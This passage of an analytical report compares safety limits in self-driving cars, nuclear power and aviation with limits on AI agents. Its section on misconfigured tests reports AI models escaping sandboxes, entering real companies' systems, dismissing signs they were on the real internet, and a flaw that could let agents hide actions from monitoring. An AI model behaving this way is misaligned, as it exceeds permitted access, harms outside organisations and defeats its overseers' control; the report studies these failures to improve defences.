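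Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. It has five rules:

1. Do not hit another car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

RSS is meant to keep a car from ever causing an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car with traffic on every side cannot stop another driver from hitting it.

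For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. They assumed that the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and only then brakes. The gap d is:

```
d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)
```

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. b_min is the minimum rate at which the rear car then brakes, and b_max is the assumed maximum braking rate of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

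Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared before responding, and then brakes at 4 or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8. These values are illustrative, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to help set the real ones. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.25 metres before it responds and 55.1 metres while braking, about 65.4 metres in total. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 40.4 metres.

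If the gap becomes any smaller, the rear car has to respond and brake as the formula assumes. This keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the same argument then applies from that moment. The proof therefore covers a trip of any length, much as the proof about the hospital's weekly spending limit covers any number of orders.

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. At 10 metres per second squared, it would stop in 20 metres, and the rear car could hit it. Designers could assume 10 instead, which would increase the gap to 45.4 metres. If they assumed the front car could stop instantly, the gap would be 65.4 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption.

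*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that the RSS model avoids collisions along the direction of travel, but does not extend the proof to sideways movement. It also describes how to turn the proved model into code for testing in simulation, with monitors that check whether the simulated cars behave as the model assumes.

RSS scales well to heavier traffic. A car with 30 others around it calculates a limit on its acceleration for each of them and obeys the strictest, so it does 30 calculations and doesn't need to check the 435 pairs among the other cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that treating each car separately depends on a careful choice of rules. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the rule to brake for the car in front. The software would then have to consider all the cars together,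 which takes much more computation and a different kind of proof.

### From written to learned driving

RSS does not depend on how a car chooses its path, so engineers can put it around a learned driving system as easily as a hand-written one. That became useful as companies replaced their hand-written planning rules. In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver still had to supervise. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, one neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city streets. Tesla trained the network on millions of video clips. The design is "end-to-end", meaning one learned system handles everything from camera images to controls. Tesla made the same change for highway driving at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

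Proving that much code correct would have been hopeless, since at seL4's ratio of proof to code, 300,000 lines would need nearly 7 million lines of proof. Tesla describes the code that the network replaced but not which written limits, if any, still constrain the network. It is also hard to tell how much the switch itself improved safety. An unofficial tracking site that Fortune cites recorded 40 miles of city driving per critical intervention by a human, up from 21 in earlier versions, but Tesla had already moved city driving to the network before that improvement.

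Waymo also abandoned many of its specialised modules. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that "modular spaghetti becomes unmaintainable at scale" and that a few large models now let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what matters. This is close to Sutton's Bitter Lesson, and it comes from a developer with years of experience maintaining modular systems.

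But Waymo kept a separate check on the learned driver. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a validation layer in the car that checks each path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo considers this layer essential for expanding safely, because it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system makes its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks. He noted that even the best AI models still make things up, and that an error in a moving car can't be fixed by clicking "refresh". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since its rivals hope that end-to-end learning will let them catch up quickly.

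The validation layer is not entirely hand-designed either. Waymo calls it AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning, among other techniques. Checking a path against the speed limit takes simple arithmetic, but checking whether it will hit a cyclist requires predicting what the cyclist will do. If the driver and the validator both wrongly predict that the cyclist will stop, the driver may propose a bad path and the validator may approve it, which would be a common-cause failure. Waymo's experience is evidence against writing rules for how to drive, but it gives some support to written limits on what a learned driver may do.

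### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the cities where it operates:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
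| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own cars' crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and estimates of miles driven, including only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting can matter a great deal, because the human injury rate ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

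Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It does not adjust the rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers. The company acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the analysis by Waymo staff and covers 56.7 million miles.

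The reductions are too large for small errors in the method to explain. But the figure for serious injuries is less precise than it looks, because it is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58. The total distance is also less than 1% of the 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said would be needed, and Waymo has changed its software many times over that distance.

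The reduction in injury crashes was smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. This fits the limits of RSS, because a car can keep a safe distance from the one ahead and still be hit from behind.

These results measure the whole system, including its sensors, maps, learned driver, validation layer and remote staff. Estimating what the written limits contribute would require knowing how often the validation layer overruled the learned driver and how many of the rejected paths would have ended in a crash.

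### The school-bus recalls

An automated driving system can have a low crash rate and still have a serious gap in its rules. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, and wait until it has finished. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but drove on before it had finished.

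NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces this to a conflict between two reasonable requirements. The cars had to stay stopped for a loading bus but also avoid blocking priority vehicles, which included school buses. Both requirements had been in the software for some time when a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way by driving it past the bus.

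This resembles the contradiction that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had avoided eight years earlier, in which a duty to make way for one vehicle conflicts with a duty to stop for another. It also shows how XCON's maintenance problem can occur in a car. Waymo had changed the information that its rule about priority vehicles relied on, without editing that rule or adding another, and testing before the release had not revealed the effect.

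Waymo distributed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on September 22. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on October 17 after media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The last update came 56 days after the first known case. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but there had been no collisions. In December Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The recall required no further work because Waymo owned all the vehicles and had already updated them.

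The correction is a small change that gives staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of its way, and it reached every car within two weeks. A company could hardly correct 3,067 human drivers that quickly. This is one of the best arguments for software rules at scale, although a bad rule can reach every car just as quickly.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the correction. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported in January that the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year. On January 12, another car passed a bus in Austin for a different reason. According to a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped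 correctly and then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

Other gaps appeared as Waymo's service grew. On April 20, 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo made operational changes the same day. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles whose software could slow the car for standing water and then drive into it. In June, Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving, according to an NHTSA recall notice (2026).

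### AI agents in misconfigured tests

The best-documented failures of limits on AI agents in 2026 occurred during safety tests. To test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, developers give it a fictional company to attack inside an isolated computing environment, or sandbox. They usually switch off the public version's safeguards to measure what the model can do. Safety then depends on the sandbox and any caution the model learned in training.

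Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had assumed that the models could not reach the internet, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left some of the test machines connected to it. Anthropic's instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but did not limit where they could look for their target. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website.

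Anthropic found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a different failure on July 21. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In the Anthropic cases, the connection was already open.

At first Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. But it later concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate independently.

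Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had "largely" relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. Anthropic paused external tests while it added other layers. Testers must now verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, state which systems the model may approach, and monitor runs as they happen. They must also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area. For its own tests, Anthropic trained a classifier that can block an action before it takes effect and alert a person.

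Anthropic also recommends wording boundaries as instructions instead of descriptions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the agent turns out to have access, the second wording doesn't forbid using it. Similarly, if the hospital told its agent "You cannot order controlled drugs" and somebody later connected the wrong supplier's catalogue, the agent could order them and would have no instruction not to.

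Google confirmed a similar case on September 18. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies in May, during a test that Irregular also ran. Irregular had mistakenly left internet access on in some of its test environments, and the name of a fictional company matched a real web domain. Google said Gemini stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, and that the incidents caused no damage. Google worked with Irregular to change the procedures, and Irregular reported that it had fixed the known problems and added safeguards.

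### Wrong, missing and misconfigured rules

These cases look alike in headlines but need different fixes. A wrong or missing rule is a specification gap. A rule is misconfigured if people chose the right limit but did not put it into effect.

| Case | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong rule: making way took priority over staying stopped | Changed the order of priority |
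| School bus, January 2026 | Correct stop, but a person supplied a false fact | Under investigation in March 2026 |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Probably a missing rule | Operational changes and a recall |
| Anthropic's tests | Misconfigured isolation, and no rule about permitted targets | Checks before each evaluation, explicit boundaries and live monitoring |
| Google's test | Misconfigured isolation | New testing procedures and safeguards |
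| OpenAI's test, July 2026 | An unknown flaw in the software that enforced the isolation | Also led Anthropic to strengthen its own sandboxes |

The classification is less certain for learned systems. A car that enters a closed construction zone may have no rule against doing so, or it may fail to recognise that the zone is closed. Waymo could explain the first school-bus failure because its software still had identifiable features whose priorities engineers could change. In a purely end-to-end driver, engineers could not identify which rule had taken priority, and the repair would probably require more training and testing.

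Maintainers also have to look for each kind of error differently. They can look for wrong rules by testing combinations of rules after every change, including changes to the predictions that the rules use. To find missing rules, they need people who can think of new situations or simulations that can generate them. To find a misconfiguration, they have to check the running system, because the written rules are correct. A formal proof that a sandbox blocks the internet would not have helped in Anthropic's tests if the people who set up the machines had left the connection open.

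Anthropic and Irregular failed to maintain the rule against internet access, although it took only one sentence to write. This counts against the claim that explicit limits scale, because maintaining a limit includes keeping it in force across thousands of runs, several companies and many test environments. Defenders of explicit design can fairly reply that the failure doesn't show such limits don't work, since a limit nobody switched on has not been tested.

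Irregular's environments also became a shared cause of failure across the industry. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all attributed incidents to misconfigured tests at Irregular. All three developers had relied on the same outside tester, which each might have counted as an additional safeguard.

Even so, the developers responded partly by adding more explicit limits, with good reason. It is easier to get a clear answer about whether a machine can reach the internet than about whether a model will behave well with that access. But more limits require more maintenance. If a test has five limits, each with an independent 1% chance of being misconfigured, about 5% of tests will have at least one that needs fixing.

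Anthropic had already struggled with this kind of work in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Anthropic writes that by the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flawed ones were accumulating faster than staff could fix them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and rebuilt the system so that every environment had to meet an agreed specification. During that month it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the automatic checks still depended on careful review.

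Disagreements about a cause can also make it unclear which repair will work. Irregular attributed the matching company name to human oversight, but also noted that somebody can register a domain after a test is designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that repeated checks would directly address only the problem of later registration. If the domain existed from the start, the first check should have found it.

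### Uncounted successes and selective disclosure

Case reports describe failures, and nobody publishes how often the limits held. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but this is not the sandbox's failure rate. In some of the other runs the sandbox may have worked, and in others the connection may have been open without the model using it. To estimate the failure rate, Anthropic would have to know how many environments were misconfigured. The fourth incident shows that the initial count of failures was also too low.

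Developers also choose much of what they disclose. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular told Google about the incidents at the end of July, about seven weeks before Google confirmed them. Google believed it did not have to disclose them publicly because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. Irregular has not given a total, and The Record notes that it used phrases such as "a handful" instead. Four developers have acknowledged incidents, but this doesn't mean their limits failed more often than those of companies that have published nothing.

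Driving has better records because US law requires operators to report crashes, but this requirement leaves gaps. The early school-bus cases, for example, involved no collision, and NHTSA opened its investigation because of media reports.

The comparison between cars and agents also has limits. A car can steer, accelerate and brake, and engineers can state many of its dangers as distances and speeds. Pedestrians may behave unpredictably, but they don't usually look for gaps in the car's rules. The hospital's agent has 40 tools, some of which accept any text the model can write, and a fraudulent supplier may study its rules to get around them. Waymo's task was much narrower, and it still needed years of work and hundreds of millions of miles to find rules about school buses, floods and roadworks that its cars did not handle properly.

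## How aviation, nuclear power and other industries handle complex systems

Byrnes drew his list of high-reliability requirements from devices that one team could understand thoroughly. An airliner or a nuclear power station is too large for that, so engineers in those industries have found ways to reduce how much they must specify, prove or test. Several of these methods suit AI agents, but others rely on properties that trained models don't have.

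### Small protection systems beside large control systems

A nuclear power station's control system continually adjusts pumps, valves and control rods to keep power, temperature and pressure where the operators want them. A separate protection system only compares a few measurements, such as coolant pressure, with fixed limits, and shuts down the reactor if they pass those limits. US regulations require the two systems to be separate enough that the protection system still meets all its requirements after any single component of the control system fails.

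In a common design, four channels measure the same quantity, and the reactor shuts down if any two detect a problem. A single faulty channel can therefore neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the electrical power fails, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction.

In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum distinguish the complexity of a problem from the complexity of the program that solves it. Problem complexity is the complexity of the simplest version of the application that is still complete and accurate, so better programming can't remove it. Separating safety from control gives the safety system a simpler problem to solve because, for example, a power plant's protection system doesn't have to generate electricity efficiently.

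Even an easy problem can lead to software that is hard to maintain. In the late 1980s, the Darlington power station in Ontario used software in its shutdown systems. Canada's nuclear regulator withheld a licence until reviewers had compared the code with tables of required behaviour. It later made the operator redesign the software because the approved version would have been too hard to maintain.

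The hospital can copy this separation by keeping its spending gateway small and separate from the purchasing agent. The gateway is not separate if it reads the list of approved suppliers from a database that the agent can edit. If the purchasing office also uses the gateway to forecast demand and evaluate bulk discounts, the gateway will gradually become a second purchasing agent that someone has to check.

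### Simplex and runtime assurance

A protection system can usually only shut the plant down. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described a more flexible version called Simplex, which is the main source of the runtime monitor with fallback. According to Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, Simplex combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

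One of Sha's examples is sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program may contain errors, while a slow one has a correctness proof. The system works like this:

1. A verified component holds the records and lets the fast program rearrange them but not delete or alter them.
2. The fast program sorts the records within a time limit.
3. A checker goes through the result once to confirm that each record is in order.
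4. If a record is out of order or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list.

The result is correct no matter who wrote the fast program, even if a person sorted the records by hand. Checking 1,000 records takes 999 comparisons, while sorting them with a simple method such as bubble sort may take 499,500. The time limit in step 2 therefore has to leave enough time for the slow program.

Sha also questioned the common belief that several different versions of a program make a system robust. He used a simple model in which a program of complexity C, built with effort E, completes a mission without failing with probability e^(−C/E). If C is 1 and E is 10, one program succeeds 90.5% of the time. Dividing the same effort among three versions that vote makes each version less reliable, and the majority is right only 83.3% of the time, even if the versions fail independently.

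Suppose the team puts half its effort into a fallback that is a tenth as complex. The fallback succeeds 98.0% of the time. With ten times the total effort, the three versions now beat a single program, 99.7% to 99.0%, but the fallback reaches 99.8%. These figures assume a perfect checker, and the formula is a plausible assumption about software, not a measured law. Still, they show why limited effort may be better put into a small fallback than into more copies of the complex part. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois slide deck based on Sha's slides, says the complex part offers better performance and the simple part higher reliability.

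The standards organisation ASTM has since turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269, the current version of which is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which is evidence about how developers built and tested a function before it went into use. The safety monitor can observe the complex function (a machine-learning autopilot, for example), its effect on the aircraft, or both, and it switches control to a recovery function if either goes wrong.

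Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies an earlier version of the standard to learned components. It acknowledges that such a component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep this from affecting safety. Ideally, engineers would formally verify that architecture. This is a large task even for small software, as the 20 person-years spent on seL4's proof suggest, but far smaller than verifying a neural network.

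### Reaching a safe state in time

One of ASTM's examples is ground collision avoidance, which takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force credits the version in its F-16 fighters with saving more than ten pilots.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. The system takes half a second to respond and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 30 metres per second squared. The aircraft loses 50 metres during the delay and about 167 metres while pulling up, for a total of about 217 metres. A monitor that acts at 300 metres will therefore save the aircraft, while one that acts at 150 metres will be too late. If the monitor acted at 1,000 metres to be safe, it would keep interrupting pilots who meant to fly low.

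Simplex therefore needs a known safe state, and the fallback must be able to reach it in time from every situation in which the monitor leaves the complex part in charge. An aircraft can reach such a state by climbing away from the ground. Shutting down a reactor is not enough, because its fuel still produces heat at about 6% to 7% of full power immediately afterwards, and operators have to cool it for days. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled nearly all the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

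In 2026, OpenAI built Control Room, a central mechanism for stopping AI models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the engine running a model needs permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. If staff or a monitor has stopped the task, Control Room denies permission. If Control Room breaks down or is attacked, the engine gets no permission and blocks every request, much as a loss of power drops a reactor's control rods. This arrangement began with research on the most advanced models.

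The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the system stores earlier permissions for a short time. If 1,000 agents each made one tool call a second, they could make up to 35,000 more calls before stopping. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to intervene. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Thirty-five seconds is short enough when an agent is slowly filling a shopping basket, but too long when the agent can email a patient's records in that time. The "stop" response, which is not subject to Ashby's bound, is therefore most useful before an irreversible step. The hospital could let its agent draft emails freely and have the gateway hold each one until the checks finish.

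### Tracing requirements to code and tests

For aircraft software that has no simpler fallback, aviation relies mainly on DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American organisation RTCA that regulators accept as a way to get software approved. The worse a failure could be, the more work the standard requires.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Coverage that tests must reach |
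|---|---|---:|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

Developers have to trace each requirement to more detailed requirements, then to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace in the opposite direction, and remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

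The coverage rule for level A limits the number of tests needed as combinations multiply. Suppose the hospital's engine allows an order if the supplier is approved and either the price is within the limit or a manager has agreed. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can show that each condition changes the decision on its own. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests instead of 2^n. For 20 conditions, that could mean 21 tests instead of about a million. The smaller set can miss errors that depend on a particular combination, so it doesn't replace a review of the requirements.

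Published estimates of the extra cost range from about 25% to more than 100% of ordinary development costs. Many of these estimates come from consultants who sell certification services. At level A, people other than the developers also have to check that many of the objectives have been met.

Trained models fit this scheme badly. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in loops, so a single input may execute nearly every statement. Tests could therefore reach almost full coverage without showing whether the weights are right. Developers also can't trace a requirement such as "recognise a runway in fog" to particular weights, or remove the weights that serve no requirement. After a change to ordinary code, they can often work out which parts to test again, but retraining a model may change every weight.

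Regulators have responded by looking for different evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that favours gradual adoption, beginning with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes models whose training has finished from those that continue to learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has developed "learning assurance", in which developers define the conditions a system will operate in, show that the data represent them, and test whether the trained model performs well there. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI, with comments open until February 2026. The proposal covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, not autonomous AI pilots.

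The hospital could apply much of DO-178C to its policy engine, which is ordinary software with explicit rules. If each of its 133 rules had a stated purpose and its own tests, a clerk who changed rule 4 would know what to check. This traceability would make the engine easier to maintain, but it would not make the agent behind it more predictable.

### Redundant versions that fail together

Engineers often guard against a faulty part by adding a backup. This works well for bearings that wear out and circuits that burn out, because they tend to fail at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and identical copies of a program will make the same mistake on the same input. In the 1970s and 1980s, some researchers proposed having separate teams write different versions of a program and using the output that most of them agree on.

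John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption behind this in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately from one specification. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million new inputs.

The programs were good overall. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. Programmers working separately had trouble with the same difficult cases, sometimes for different reasons.

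Redundancy still helped. Averaged over every possible group of three versions, a majority vote went wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, roughly one-nineteenth of the rate for a single version. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 1 in a million. Supporters of the approach objected that professional teams with stricter methods would do better. They may well, but a designer would have to demonstrate that rather than assume it.

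Nuclear engineers allow for common-cause failure. In one standard method, they assume that a fixed share of each component's failures, called beta, will also disable its backups. Suppose a pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and beta is 5%. Two pumps then fail together about 51 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. Adding a third pump only reduces this to about 50. More identical pumps can't help with the shared cause, but a pump with a different design or power supply might.

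*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety methods. Ten methods that always fail together protect no better than one. Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these conditions, with notable differences.

One such condition is a sudden jump in capability, which could take models past the level at which several methods work. Another is safety methods so burdensome that developers may decide not to use them. The paper's claims about these failures rest on reasoning, whereas Knight and Leveson could measure the failures they studied. The paper also mainly covers training and design methods and leaves out monitoring, which may fail for different reasons.

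Dung and Mai advise giving more weight to methods that fail differently, even if each is less reliable by itself. This may be inconvenient, because training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and steering a model's internal representations all fit easily into current practice. Dung and Mai also consider Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals, but it would need a new architecture and much more research to combine with the others. Developers therefore have a reason to combine the methods that are most alike.

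OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and says that the Hugging Face incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now depends heavily on both sandboxing and monitoring during training, but the two can still share weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI reported that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

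### What testing can establish

Aviation authorities generally want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not establish such a low failure rate for software.

If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), a formula that also appears in the University of Illinois slides. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would complete it only 5% of the time. That requires λT to be about 3. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 342 years.

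A year of perfect operation on those 1,000 copies would support a rate of about one failure in 3 million hours. That evidence is about 340 times too weak, and the test has to start again after any important change to the software. Mobileye's engineers rejected counting miles for the same reason.

Butler and Finelli considered two shortcuts. The first is to fix errors as testing finds them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but the extrapolation would have to go far beyond the data. The second is to test several versions for a shorter time and multiply their failure rates. That assumes the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment had made doubtful, and confirming it to the necessary precision would take about as much testing as the original problem required.

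Developers can test AI agents faster by running many copies in simulation. To show with 95% confidence that the hospital's agent breaks a rule on fewer than one order in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 simulated orders without a violation. If each order takes two minutes and 100 copies run in parallel, the test takes ten hours, and the hospital could repeat it for every new model. Showing a rate below one in a billion the same way would take about 114 years.

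The simulated orders also have to resemble real ones, because running a test for longer won't reveal a kind of failure that the test can't produce. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

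Butler and Finelli's result favours designs in which a small part, supported by evidence other than tests, such as a proof, limits the harm that the rest of the system can do. It doesn't favour learned safety over explicit design, because tests alone can't establish extremely high reliability for either.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Small parts and good tests may not make a system safe if the danger comes from how the parts interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. Operators thought the valve was shut and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

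Perrow classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to step in. He argued that systems with both properties will inevitably have some accidents, however well people run them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

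He also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on organisations. Tight coupling requires fixed procedures and central control because there is no time to discuss a response, but complexity requires people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening.

Safeguards can add to a system's complexity. Before the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan began operating, its designers added metal plates to the bottom of the vessel as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

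Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow with studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people ran hazardous operations for long periods with few accidents. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. In 1993, Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

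Another critic, Andrew Hopkins, objected that Perrow offered no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so people could classify a system after an accident to fit the theory. He added that many disasters happen because managers ignored warnings, with no mysterious interaction involved. The lack of a clear measure is a serious weakness for predicting how often AI agents will fail. Complexity and coupling are more useful as a list of things designers can change.

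The hospital's agent becomes tightly coupled when it can sign a contract, pay the supplier and cancel an older contract within seconds. The hospital could hold every payment to a new supplier for 24 hours, which would give staff time to spot a fraud without a rule for each kind of fraud. The delay would also affect honest suppliers, and urgent orders would need exceptions, each of which would make the system a little more complex.

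### Constraints derived from unwanted outcomes

Leveson rejected the idea that designers have to accept such accidents. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen because people and machines fail to enforce the right constraints, even when every part works as specified. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is the hazard analysis that one commenter recommended to Byrnes. It has four steps, which the hospital could apply like this:

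1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A patient going without a critical drug is a loss. Stock too low to last until the next delivery is a hazard that could lead to it.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The purchasing office sets limits for the agent, the agent sends orders to suppliers, and delivery records tell the agent what has arrived.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit an action, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
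4. **Explain how each could happen.** The agent may fail to reorder a drug because the database still lists a cancelled delivery as on its way.

Each answer leads to a constraint. In the last case, the agent must not treat a delivery as reliable until the supplier has confirmed it that day.

With one control action per tool, 40 tools require 160 questions in step 3, fewer than the 780 possible pairs of tools. The work grows faster than this count suggests, because the answers depend on context and two agents may control the same stock. Analysts can also overlook a loss. If nobody mentions patient privacy, the method won't produce a rule about it.

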